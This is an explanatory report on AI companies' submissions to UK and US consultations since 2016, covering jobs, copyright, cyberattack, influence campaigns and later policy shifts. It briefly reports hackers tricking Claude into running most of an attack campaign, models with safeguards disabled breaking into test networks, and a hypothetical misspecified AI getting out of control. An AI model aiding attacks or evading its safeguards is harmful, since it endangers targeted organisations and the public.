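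Mike Wilson of the robot maker ABB, who testified beside Coplin, said that robots had taken over "dirty, demanding and dangerous jobs" and made British car makers competitive enough to employ thousands of people they otherwise wouldn't have. Angus Knowles-Cutler of Deloitte had just told the MPs that the industry employed many fewer people than in the 1970s. Both claims could be true, since the factories might have closed without robots. But Wilson also wanted manufacturers to consider "using automation rather than employing people to do those jobs", which would replace workers in those jobs even if the industry's total employment grew.

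DeepMind took a more balanced view in written evidence quoted by the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee. The company expected AI to make new kinds of work possible and some existing skills less relevant. Its remedy was a workforce "well-versed in digital skills and technologies, particularly STEM subjects" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics).

IBM said history suggests that technologies like AI bring "higher productivity, higher earnings, and overall job growth", according to extracts in PYMNTS. IBM's conclusion, reprinted by WRAL TechWire, says that AI "may displace jobs to other activities" but "does not replace them". That may be true of the total number of jobs without helping the people whose jobs are displaced.

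The software association SIIA worried more about too little AI than too much because productivity growth had been weak for a decade. Its response in the OSTP collection acknowledged an estimate by the president's economic advisers that automation would put pressure on 83% of jobs paying less than $20 an hour, but only 4% of those paying more than $40. SIIA still saw "no real evidence" that AI would ultimately affect employment differently from earlier technologies. As evidence, it cited relatively strong job growth in the industries that invested most in software between 1997 and 2012, but growing industries can also afford more software. SIIA wanted better training and, unusually for a trade association, suggested that governments could encourage collective bargaining and minimum wages.

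The trade association CCIA told OSTP that "AI does not mean automation". It cited a study estimating that AI would add between $1.49 trillion and $2.95 trillion to the world economy over ten years. Facebook, a CCIA member, had commissioned that study, and it cited the same figures in its own response without mentioning job losses. FedScoop reported that the Center for Data Innovation called the fear of higher unemployment an alarmist myth.

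Microsoft's letter to Washington was gloomier than Coplin's testimony. It said the disruption from fast automation "could initially most impact those who are struggling to survive".

### How the same jobs gave 47% and 9%

Both sides argued about two estimates. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, an economist and a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, published "The Future of Employment" in 2013. They began by labeling 70 occupations as automatable or not, choosing ones that they and other researchers felt confident about. An occupation counted as automatable if state-of-the-art equipment could do its tasks, given enough data.

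Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model on those 70 labels. It used nine features from a US government database, such as how much manual dexterity, originality or negotiation a job needs, because machines did these things badly. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable. They called anything above 70% high risk, and 47% of American workers were in such occupations. They later matched the results to British occupations for Deloitte and got 35%. SIIA misreported the American figure as 47% of occupations.

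In 2016 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published an alternative estimate by Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, who objected that people with the same job title do different tasks. They used a survey in which workers in 21 countries described their own tasks, estimated how those tasks related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, and calculated an automation risk for each person instead of each occupation. They found that only 9% of workers had a risk above 70%.

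An invented example shows how the count can fall so far. Suppose 100 bookkeepers have an average risk of 72%. Counting by occupation puts all 100 in the high-risk group. But suppose 40 of them do only routine ledger work and have a risk of 90%, while the other 60 also advise clients and have a risk of 60%. Counting each worker separately puts only the 40 in the high-risk group. Much of the dispute was therefore about which workers fell above the high-risk cut-off, since the OECD study had taken its technical judgements from Frey and Osborne.

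Advising clients protects a bookkeeper's job only if the employer still needs someone to advise them. Osborne gave the MPs the example of the typing pools of the 1950s. Word-processing software eliminated typists' jobs even though it couldn't chat with colleagues or make coffee. Knowles-Cutler gave a counterexample from consulting. A day's work that took him 12 hours as a junior analyst in 1985 had recently taken a young colleague 40 minutes, yet the industry had grown.

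Neither percentage was a forecast of job losses by a certain date. Frey and Osborne wrote that the jobs were potentially automatable over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and did not estimate how many would be lost. The OECD figure had no date either. Knowles-Cutler told the MPs that 35% of British jobs could be automated in 10 to 20 years "purely from a technology point of view". His estimate excluded public resistance, the difficulty of installing the technology, and whether it would be cheaper than employing people.

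The White House used both numbers as the ends of the range of estimates in a second report, in December 2016. According to ExecutiveGov, the report's three strategies were to invest in AI and train people for future jobs, both of which the companies had asked for, and to support workers through the change.

### Those who expected worse

Knowles-Cutler credited technology with creating 3.5 million British jobs in 15 years and destroying 800,000. Osborne agreed that new occupations would appear and did not predict mass unemployment, but he worried about what those occupations would pay. A truck driver replaced by a machine might find service work, but the social skills that are hardest to automate are also common, so employers don't pay much for them. Osborne and Frey had also found that better-paid occupations were at less risk, so automation could widen inequality even if everyone found another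 job.

Chris Nicholson of the AI company Skymind disagreed with the rest of the industry. He told OSTP that AI would "throw people out of work", cited America's 3.5 million truckers, and suggested looking at a basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.

The Future of Life Institute went further, calling it "quite possible (though very contentious)" that full employment would eventually stop being a sensible expectation, because many people would have no skills of significant economic value and could not easily gain any. If that is right, the training that DeepMind and SIIA recommended will fail for those people. The institute asked for research into policies that would still leave the vast majority better off.

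The truck driver who expected AI research to automate the job also warned OSTP that this "cannot happen" if unemployment was to stay below its level in the 2008 crisis. Most trucks still have drivers, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.7 million drivers of heavy trucks in 2016 and about 2.1 million in 2024. Unemployment, which had reached 10% in 2009, stayed below 5% throughout 2025. But the company Aurora began hauling freight in Texas with driverless trucks in 2025. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, had found that most people it consulted on automated trucking expected the effects on workers to take time.

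### Which workers AI reached first

Frey and Osborne had put the chance of automation at 79% for heavy-truck drivers and 4% for software application developers. So far that ranking has been wrong, because language models became good at writing prose and code while driving remained difficult to automate. The innovation charity Nesta had told the MPs that computers would struggle with products "whose final form is not fully specified in advance". Essays fit that description, and language models can write them.

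The strongest evidence of harm comes from payroll records. In "Canaries in the Coal Mine?" (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used data from ADP, the largest American payroll company, covering millions of workers each month from 2021 to July 2025. They ranked occupations by how many of each occupation's tasks a language model could do, then compared age groups. In the most exposed occupations, employment fell 6% among people aged 22 to 25 after late 2022, but rose 6% to 9% among older workers. Employment fell nearly 20% among young software developers.

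Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared jobs more and less exposed to AI within the same firm in the same month, to account for companies that might have cut junior staff because they were doing badly. They still found a 13% relative fall in employment for the youngest group. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do a task for them. Young people's employment held up in occupations where people mostly use it to learn or to check their work.

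That comparison can't rule out every explanation other than AI. Technology firms hired too many programmers during the pandemic, and then interest rates rose. If a firm responded by cutting young programmers but not young receptionists, the result would look like an effect of AI.

"Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects" (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found that chatbots had an average effect close to zero on Danish workers' earnings and hours, with margins of error that ruled out anything larger than 1%. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared workers who had taken up chatbots with those who hadn't, before and after the chatbots arrived. Users reported saving about 3% of their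 working time.

These results are less contradictory than they look. Humlum and Vestergaard mainly followed people who already had jobs, whereas the American losses are among people trying to start a career. Denmark's labour market also differs from America's, and the Danish data stop in 2024, before AI systems could do much work unsupervised.

In a 2026 paper, "Labor market impacts of AI", Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, which sells AI to employers, measured exposure to AI using estimates of what language models can do and records of what people use Claude for. They applied this measure to the US government's monthly household survey. Unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers had not risen noticeably compared with workers who had no exposure. But people aged 22 to 25 were about 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a job in an exposed occupation, a result that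 was only just statistically significant. The most exposed workers also earned 47% more on average than the unexposed, the opposite of the pattern Osborne had worried about.

### A tool can assist people and still reduce jobs

Coplin's own example, the call centre, shows the difficulty with asking whether AI assists workers or replaces them. In "Generative AI at Work" (2025), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, which the agents could use or ignore. The paper reports that agents with the tool resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and that the least experienced gained the most.

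This is assistance in Coplin's sense. But if customers bring the same number of problems, the work of 100 agents now takes 87 (100 ÷ 1.15), and the company will keep all 100 only if it finds 15% more work for them. Knowles-Cutler's industry found far more work for its analysts, but Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in 2025 that AI agents had allowed the company to reduce its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000.

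IBM's experience is closer to what it told the White House. In 2023 its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, expected AI to replace about 7,800 back-office jobs within five years. Two years later he said that AI had taken over the work of a couple of hundred people in human resources, and that IBM's total workforce had grown because it had hired more programmers and salespeople. Jobs did move to "other activities", although a human-resources clerk can't easily become a programmer.

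The claim that AI would assist workers rather than replace them has held up for most people who already had jobs, at least up to early 2026. Many of them work somewhat faster with AI, and there is no sign yet of the mass unemployment that the companies dismissed. The claim looks doubtful for people starting their careers. The standard remedy of teaching digital skills also looks doubtful, because young programmers have struggled despite having the skills DeepMind recommended, though older programmers with the same skills have done well.

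The household survey is too small to settle this. If it reached 400 young people in exposed occupations in a given month and 5% were unemployed, the margin of error would be about two percentage points, enough to hide a serious rise in unemployment. Payroll records are large enough, but they rarely show which firms use AI or what for. Linking them to data on AI use would show whether firms that adopt AI stop hiring beginners while similar firms keep hiring them. Tax records could then show whether the people who weren't hired found work that pays as well, which was Osborne's question in 2016.

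Later data will also help show why jobs for young programmers fell. If interest rates and overhiring caused the fall, those jobs should recover as the pressures ease. If AI caused it, job losses should spread to older workers or other occupations as the systems improve. Most of the data so far come from before models wrote most of the code at the leading developers.

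## Risks that the submissions barely mentioned

Officials in London and Washington asked about jobs, and most companies answered in some way. Far fewer respondents wrote about certain dangers that governments now worry about, such as AI that breaks into computer networks or helps someone make a biological weapon.

The table below compares eleven submissions. Ten are from the 2016 OSTP collection: Google, Microsoft, the start-up group Engine, the software association SIIA, the Niskanen Center, the law professor James Cooper, both versions from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), and two small AI companies, Talla and Columbus Research. Talla was a start-up interested in chatbots for schools, and Columbus Research used AI to analyse student records and control robots. The eleventh is the evidence that Kaltheuner and Polatin-Reuben wrote for Privacy International in 2017. These are a small share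 of the 161 responses that Felten and Lyons counted and the more than 200 that the Lords received, so a risk missing from the table may appear in other submissions.

"C" means the risk is one of the main dangers the respondent discusses, and "m" means the respondent mentions it briefly or partially. A risk still counts if the respondent raised it only to dismiss it. A dash means the risk is absent. A plus sign means the text presents the subject as a benefit but not as a risk.

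| Risk | Google | Microsoft | Talla | Columbus | Engine | SIIA | Niskanen | Cooper | Privacy International | FLI (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions | C | C | C | – | – | C | – | C | C | – |
| Lost jobs | – | m | m | m | + | C | C | – | – | C |
| Accidents or loss of control | C | C | – | C | m | – | C | – | m | C |
| AI in weapons | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | m | C |
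| Loss of privacy | m | m | C | – | C | – | – | – | C | – |
| AI-assisted cyberattack | + | – | – | m | + | – | – | – | – | – |
| Help with biological weapons | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Synthetic media and influence campaigns | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | m | – |
| Harm to authors from training data | + | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Harm to children or dependent chatbot users | – | – | m | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
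| Energy use | + | – | – | – | + | – | – | – | – | + |
| Concentrated power | – | m | – | – | – | – | – | – | m | – |

If FLI's two versions count separately, the top five rows have 29 mentions out of a possible 55, and the other seven rows have five out of 77. Some of this contrast was inevitable, because those seven are in the table because they looked neglected. Nonprofits also left out risks. FLI wrote nothing about biased decisions, and Privacy International wrote nothing about lost jobs.

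### Why a respondent might say nothing

A submission may have left out a risk because the technology did not exist yet, because the consultation's questions did not invite the subject, or because the respondent had a reason to avoid it. Immature technology is a poor explanation if researchers had demonstrated the danger before the deadline. Self-interest is the hardest explanation to establish. It is more plausible if a company discussed the subject only as a benefit, and less plausible if respondents without the same interest also left out the risk.

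Respondents could raise any risk under OSTP's eleventh topic, which covered anything else they thought it should consider. But six of the eleven topics concerned research, training, data sets or prizes, and the one on "safety and control" suggested malfunctions more than deliberate misuse. The word limit also left little room to go beyond OSTP's list.

### Copyright

In 2016 Google told OSTP that "flexible, well-designed limitations and exceptions" to copyright, which allow some copying without permission, could spur new technologies. Google named no risk to the authors whose work a developer might copy.

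Google knew that authors could object to the use of their books, because authors had sued it in 2005 for scanning millions of books without permission. Google won on appeal in October 2015, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2016, three months before the OSTP deadline. That September, *The Guardian* reported that Google researchers had trained a language model on about 11,000 novels, and that some of the novelists were unhappy to learn of it.

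OSTP had asked about both legal implications and training data, so its questions don't explain the omission. Self-interest is a more likely explanation, since Google wanted the exceptions for itself. But Google had just won in court and may have thought the matter was settled. It also could not have known that such models would later write prose that competes with the novelists' work.

The lawsuits came once the models could do that. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and many authors, artists and music companies have also sued developers. The American cases mostly depend on "fair use", the kind of flexible copyright exception that Google had praised.

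The largest widely known settlement so far is Anthropic's. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from millions of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion for the piracy, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, with the top figure reserved for wilful infringement, so losing at trial could have cost between $360 million and $72 billion. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer that buys one copy of each book and scans it owes the authors nothing more.

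Other judges have been less favorable to developers. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors who sued had presented too little evidence of harm. But he wrote that training without permission would often be unlawful, because large numbers of machine-written books could ruin the market for the originals. Earlier, in February 2025, another judge ruled against Ross Intelligence, which used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing research tool.

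Google still wants copyright exceptions. In a letter to a House of Commons committee, Google (2025) wrote that models learn "in much the same way as people do" and contain no copies of what they learned from. Courts disagree about whether models contain copies. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image generator was not itself an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics, because the models could reproduce the lyrics on request.

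Google asked the UK to let developers copy material for any purpose unless the owner opts out. A website's owner can opt out by adding a line to a small file that lists what automated visitors may collect. This works for a newspaper, but not for a novelist whose book has been copied to a pirate site, because the novelist can't edit that site's file.

Google also opposed a general duty to disclose training data, partly because there is no complete register of who owns which works. It pointed out that courts can already order disclosure in a particular case. But an author has to suspect copying before going to court, and without disclosure may have little reason to suspect it.

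### Cyberattack

Two respondents raised related risks in 2016, but neither warned that attackers would use AI. John Watson of Columbus Research warned that a well-meaning researcher with a cloud account could accidentally release "rogue systems" that overwhelm networks or act against their users. He suggested software to watch internet traffic for such behaviour, registration of some AI developers, or voluntary monitoring by cloud companies. David Verhey, a lawyer with AI clients, wrote that billions of connected devices would give attackers more ways in, and wanted AI to help defend the devices.

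*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, February 2018) gave the fullest early account of deliberate misuse. It considered technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. Its 26 authors, among them Dario Amodei, included people from Oxford, Cambridge and OpenAI.

The main argument was about cost. Attackers usually have to choose between reaching many people and fooling them well. Suppose, for illustration, that a fraudulent email tailored to one person takes $20 worth of a criminal's time and works once in 20 attempts. The criminal then spends $400 per victim, so only fairly rich people are worth attacking. If software can write an equally good email for one cent, the cost per victim falls to 20 cents, and almost everyone is worth attacking.

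Brundage and colleagues also expected AI to find flaws in software and write the code to exploit them. In one of their scenarios, large companies use neural networks to find and fix such flaws, but criminals adopt the same method a year or two later and demand €300 each from tens of millions of people. In another, AI works out which advertisement will tempt a robot's administrator, and a freelancer writes the malicious code. Brundage and colleagues called these scenarios illustrations and said AI might not outperform human hackers "for some time".

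By December 2026, two OpenAI models could break into a well-defended simulated company network without human help. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on a network that had strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In April, a model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network for the first time. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

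Thesis9 also lists what made the test easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The public version should refuse much of this work, but safeguards can fail. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had tricked its Claude model into doing most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations, and that a few of the attacks had succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the December results by telling organisations to reassess their defences now.

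The 2018 forecast was therefore right about the direction but too early on automated hacking, since nothing like GPT-6.2 Astra existed when its five-year period ended in 2023. Brundage and colleagues left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the long run. That is still unclear, because defenders can use the same models to find flaws and fix them.

Some of the technology did not yet exist in 2016, but that only partly explains why the submissions barely mentioned these risks. The US military's research agency had announced years earlier a contest in which machines would attack and repair each other's software without human help. Seven machines competed in it in Las Vegas on 4 August, 13 days after the OSTP deadline. Brundage and colleagues also note that a White House workshop in 2016 had raised malicious use.

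Self-interest doesn't explain the omission well either. Google mentioned its malware filters and Engine praised two security start-ups, and companies that sell protection have good reason to talk about attacks. A better explanation is probably the wording of the questions, along with a habit in the field of treating safety as accident prevention. Nobody in 2016 could have been expected to foresee the pace of progress. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (Geo News, 2026) reports that even the AI Security Institute, which tests these models, was surprised in 2026.

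### Influence campaigns

Brundage and colleagues also expected AI to produce targeted propaganda and manipulated videos. When the University of Cambridge announced their work, it spoke of "an unprecedented rise in the use of 'bots'" to manipulate elections, news and social media over the next decade.

The two campaigns that OpenAI disclosed on 8 October 2026 had more mixed results. The Record reported in "OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT" (October 2026) that the company had banned accounts behind both. The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, staffed by local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of the claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished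 nearly 100 articles under those names. The Iranian operators also posted AI-written comments on social media, which seem to have drawn little attention.

The comments most resembled the bots in the 2018 forecast, and they did worst. The operators did better when they used AI to supply material to an institution or publication that readers might trust. But this evidence comes from two campaigns that OpenAI caught. More skilful operators may have escaped notice, and OpenAI can't see what people do with models that run on their own computers.

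The submissions said little about AI-generated political manipulation mostly because the technology was still primitive. In July 2016 software could not write a convincing news article, and Brundage and colleagues, writing in 2018, describe synthetic faces from only a few years earlier as crude. Political manipulation by people was already known. In June 2015 *The New York Times Magazine* had described a Russian office full of paid internet commenters, but a respondent would have had to guess that AI would one day write such comments.

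A year later, Kaltheuner and Polatin-Reuben told the Lords that software that selects what each person sees could narrow the range of information they encounter, and raised "the ethics of subtle manipulation". They were more concerned with personalised services than with foreign propaganda. On the day they submitted their evidence, Facebook disclosed that accounts probably run from Russia had bought about 3,000 Facebook advertisements.

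### Biology, chatbots, energy and computing power

The use of AI to make biological weapons is the clearest case of a danger that respondents had little chance to foresee. FLI mentioned such weapons only to compare the treaties on them with a possible treaty on autonomous weapons. An early warning came in 2022, when Fabio Urbina and colleagues set a drug-design model to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it generated 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. These were chemical rather than biological agents, and a computer design is still far from a working weapon. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help a novice make biological or chemical weapons.

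Byron Galbraith of Talla hoped that pupils without a computer could text an AI tutor at any time of day, and warned that companies must protect the data they collect from children. The response doesn't mention that a child might come to depend on a chatbot. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026.

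There had been hints of this danger. In the 1960s people confided in ELIZA, a very simple chatbot, and by 2016 Microsoft's Xiaoice was popular with Chinese teenagers. But a bot that could keep up an intimate conversation for months was still years away, so it would be unfair to expect much more of Galbraith.

Google told OSTP that machine learning was reducing the environmental impact of its data centres. By 2025, in comments on the US government's AI Action Plan, it was asking for reforms to meet "surging energy needs". Its earlier silence about rising demand need not have been self-interested, since the best evidence at the time was reassuring. In June 2016 the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that American data centres' electricity use had grown only about 4% between 2010 and 2014, and expected similarly slow growth to 2020. The same laboratory later estimated that data centres'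 share of the country's electricity use had risen from about 1.8% in 2014 to 4.4% by 2023.

The lack of attention to concentrated power is harder to excuse, since Microsoft raised it and the Lords asked about monopolies based on data. Kaltheuner and Polatin-Reuben replied that large technology companies gained most from AI because they had data on billions of people. None of the eleven texts mentions control of computing power, which now limits who can build the most capable models. OpenAI drew wide attention to computing power only in May 2018, when it calculated that the amount used in the largest training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012.

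Google and Microsoft, which rented out computing power, had some reason not to raise the subject. Start-ups had reason to raise it, but Engine said that investment was making it easier for them to compete with larger companies. It also cited larger corporations' purchases of more than 30 AI start-ups in five years as another sign of interest in the field.

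## What the companies said when governments asked again, 2023 to 2026

When the White House asked about AI again in 2025, Google wrote about chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and a shortage of electricity, none of which it had presented as a danger in 2016. Its 2025 response left out discrimination, one of its two main concerns in 2016. OpenAI changed course faster. Its chief executive asked for a licensing agency in 2023, and the company asked for protection from state laws in 2025.

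### Early 2023: regulate the use, not the model

MPs on the Science and Technology Committee questioned Google and Microsoft on 22 February 2023, twelve weeks after the release of ChatGPT (*Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2023). Hugh Milward of Microsoft UK advised them several times to regulate the uses of AI rather than AI itself. He said the technology behind face recognition can also find a cancer in a scan, a missing child or a military target. A rule against the technology would therefore prevent its use in cancer scans as well as in surveillance.

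Jen Gennai, who led Google's responsible innovation team, agreed. But rules about use don't help much if the danger lies in how the system itself behaves. Katherine Fletcher, one of the MPs, raised this problem with the example of a very capable system that is told to cure climate change and decides to get rid of all the cows. Milward did not know what a "long-term planning algorithm" was and said Microsoft was not developing one. Gennai did not share the worry that such a system could get out of control because, she said, people set the objective, choose the data and monitor the result. But people also set the objective in MIRI's kind of example, and the trouble comes from what they forgot to include in it.

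Microsoft had just begun adding ChatGPT's technology to its search engine, and a journalist's long conversation with it had gone badly. "We cannot create something in secret, as it were, and then launch it," Milward said. The company was admitting users gradually from a waiting list and fixing problems along the way. In 2016 Microsoft had compared staged testing to drug trials. In 2023 it still used stages, but it decided for itself when to move to the next one.

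Milward called the EU "a model of how not to do it." He recommended an inquiry like Mary Warnock's, as the long-term groups had in 2016, and liked that Warnock's principles had outlasted the science of the time.

### The brief enthusiasm for licences

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong". He proposed an agency that would license any project above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. He also wanted independent audits and safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape. In this framing the harm comes from what a model can do, the developer is responsible, and the remedy is government permission. None of the big developers had asked for anything like this in 2016.

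Nine days later, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, took a similar position in "Governing AI", backing licences for the most capable models and for the data centres that run them. He repeated his support to the same subcommittee in September. A licence applies before anyone has chosen a use for the model, so Smith's position is hard to reconcile with Milward's advice in February.

Other companies disagreed. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside Altman, wanted to regulate specific uses of AI, not "the technology itself". William Dally of NVIDIA said in September that uncontrollable general AI was "science fiction, not reality". Dario Amodei of Anthropic had told the senators in July that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out biological attacks. The safeguards Anthropic had to add to a new model in May 2025 partly bore out his warning.

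Two American consultations ran that spring and summer. In April the NTIA, an agency of the Commerce Department, asked how audits and other checks could make AI accountable, and received more than 1,400 comments. OpenAI supported registration and licensing for the most capable future models, and Anthropic wanted developers to register large training runs in advance. Google opposed a "Department of AI" and preferred a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement, in which the standards agency NIST would advise existing sector regulators. In May OSTP asked about national priorities, with sections on rights and safety, civil rights, democracy and jobs.

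### The 2025 request for an Action Plan

The next request came from a new administration on 6 February 2025, when OSTP asked for views through the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action* (2025). According to NITRD, the resulting plan was meant to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering companies. Officials had therefore named regulation as one of the dangers before any responses came in. They received 10,068, about 60 times as many as in 2016.

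In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google complained that policymakers had for too long paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". It called a possible lack of new energy supply the main near-term constraint on AI infrastructure. It also asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models. For uses of AI, it repeated its 2016 advice that governments should build on the rules for each sector and step in only where necessary.

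Google no longer treated advanced AI as a distant subject. It cited "progress toward Artificial General Intelligence" as a reason for the government to learn to test the most capable models for dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. The tests would be voluntary. Google also proposed "home government" testing, in which a developer works with its own government and other countries accept the result. This would save developers from repeating tests in every market, but other countries would have to trust a government that may favor its own companies.

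Google had also changed its position on responsibility, which in 2016 it placed first on the people who build a system. Now it wanted whoever has the most control over each step to be responsible for that step, and it did not want developers to be responsible for customers' misuse. If a bank used Google's model to assess loans, for example, the bank would be responsible for choosing that use and monitoring the results. That is reasonable if the bank knows enough about the model to judge whether it is suitable. Google offered documentation for this purpose but opposed any duty to disclose trade secrets, so the bank would depend on what Google chose to tell it.

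Lehane (2025), answering for OpenAI, said the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". He counted 781 AI bills in American states that year and argued that such laws would help China, because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. That difference in enforcement probably does exist for models that anyone can download. But the number of bills exaggerates the burden, since most bills fail. The National Conference of State Legislatures later counted about 100 measures that states enacted or adopted in 2025.

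Lehane proposed that companies could volunteer to share information about risks with the federal government and have it test their models. In return, they would be protected from liability, including under state rules on the security of frontier models. Two months later Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

Anthropic (2025) also wanted to stay ahead of China, but it wrote much more about what the models might do. It expected that systems able to match Nobel prizewinners in most fields and work alone for days or weeks could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Its latest model had become better at helping with parts of biological weapons development. It had also tested the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model, and found that R1 answered most questions about making such weapons even when the malicious intent was obvious.

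Anthropic therefore asked the government to build the capacity to test any powerful model, foreign or domestic. It thought developers should have to run such tests "if there is evidence" of critical national security risks. This conditional request was weaker than the licence Altman had proposed two years earlier. The deadline for the forecast about powerful AI is still a year away, but by December 2026 models could already work for hours without help, as the tests on simulated company networks showed.

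### How far China and state laws had taken over

Losing to China had become the main danger in OpenAI's answer, but not in every company's. Google wrote of a "global AI competition" and named China only in a passage about patents. Anthropic described two dangers, Chinese progress and misuse of the models. IBM (2025) put American open-source AI and an "AI diplomacy" strategy among its four priorities.

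More companies complained about state laws. Google, OpenAI and Meta all asked Washington to override at least some of them. When OSTP asked in the autumn which regulations were holding AI back, OpenAI's answer began with America's lead in the technology (Lehane, 2025), and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) blamed "conflicting state-level laws". The trade association ITI had already made the same complaint about privacy laws in 2018.

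Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 responses closely and used a Google language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to classify all 10,068 by type of respondent and worldview. Gemini assigned each respondent two of six worldviews, such as "accelerationist" or "safety advocate". In a trial, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed on about 99% of respondent types and 85% of worldviews. The researchers then refined the instructions, corrected a few errors by hand and discarded 485 responses as off-topic, unserious or vague. Of the rest, 16 came from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and investors, and 9,318 from "civil society".

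The industry was divided. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon wanted speed and few rules. Microsoft, IBM and Intel stressed trust and documentation but preferred voluntary measures. Anthropic was the most vocal on safety. Meta and IBM opposed restrictions on open models, while Anthropic wanted export limits on some model weights. Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, objected to rules based on "speculative fear", much as Hagemann had in 2016. Companies rarely mentioned discrimination, which campaigners raised often.

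The close reading is more convincing than the classification. If two models assign different worldviews to 15% of comments, they would differ on more than 1,400 of the 9,583 that remained, and they may make the same mistakes on the others. Gemini was also instructed to label any emphasis on American leadership in international competition as the view of a "national security hawk". Officials had asked about American dominance, so respondents could get that label just by repeating the question. "Civil society" is a very broad group that includes trade associations and the bank JPMorgan Chase.

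At least one quotation in the study is also wrong. Carvão and colleagues quote Anthropic as warning that the theft of one model could "collapse the export control regime", but Anthropic wrote that it could "significantly harm" it. The 2025 entries for Microsoft in the table below are based only on the parts of its response quoted in the study, so Microsoft may have discussed risks that are missing from that column.

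| | Google, 2016 | Google, 2025 | Microsoft, 2016 | Microsoft, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks named | Unsafe systems; discrimination | Too little energy; conflicting state laws; foreign barriers; misuse; national-security dangers of frontier models | Bias; lost jobs; concentrated power; unforeseen failures | Threats from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia; lack of public trust |
| Timescale | Near-term work, with AI spreading over five to ten years | Energy demand now; general AI approaching, without a date | Before AI is in wide use | Immediate, with over $50 billion of investment that year |
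| Responsible party | Builders, then specialist regulators | Whoever controls each step | Industry, government, campaigners and researchers together | Developers and the organisations that deploy AI |
| Remedy sought | Better data and tools; sector rules; self-regulation | Sector rules; federal override of state laws; voluntary tests | Shared principles; fail-safe design; staged testing | Sector rules based on risk; federal standards; wider use of AI in defence |

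### Questions about human rights

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned Google on 21 January 2026. (The heading of the committee's *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025) gives the wrong year.) Alexandria Walden, Google's head of human rights, told the committee that "anything that is illegal without AI is also illegal with AI". She praised Britain's reliance on sector regulators and said the rights most often at stake were free expression, privacy and non-discrimination.

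Baroness Kennedy asked who is responsible if an accountant relies on AI and gives a client the wrong tax bill. Walden said the profession's regulators should issue guidance. Kennedy then asked why the people who profit should not be liable, and Walden answered that responsibility depends on the harm and on each party's role in it. Tom Gordon, an MP, asked who should deal with risks such as extinction if developers don't. Walden described Google's internal checks and its published work on general AI, but did not say who else would be responsible.

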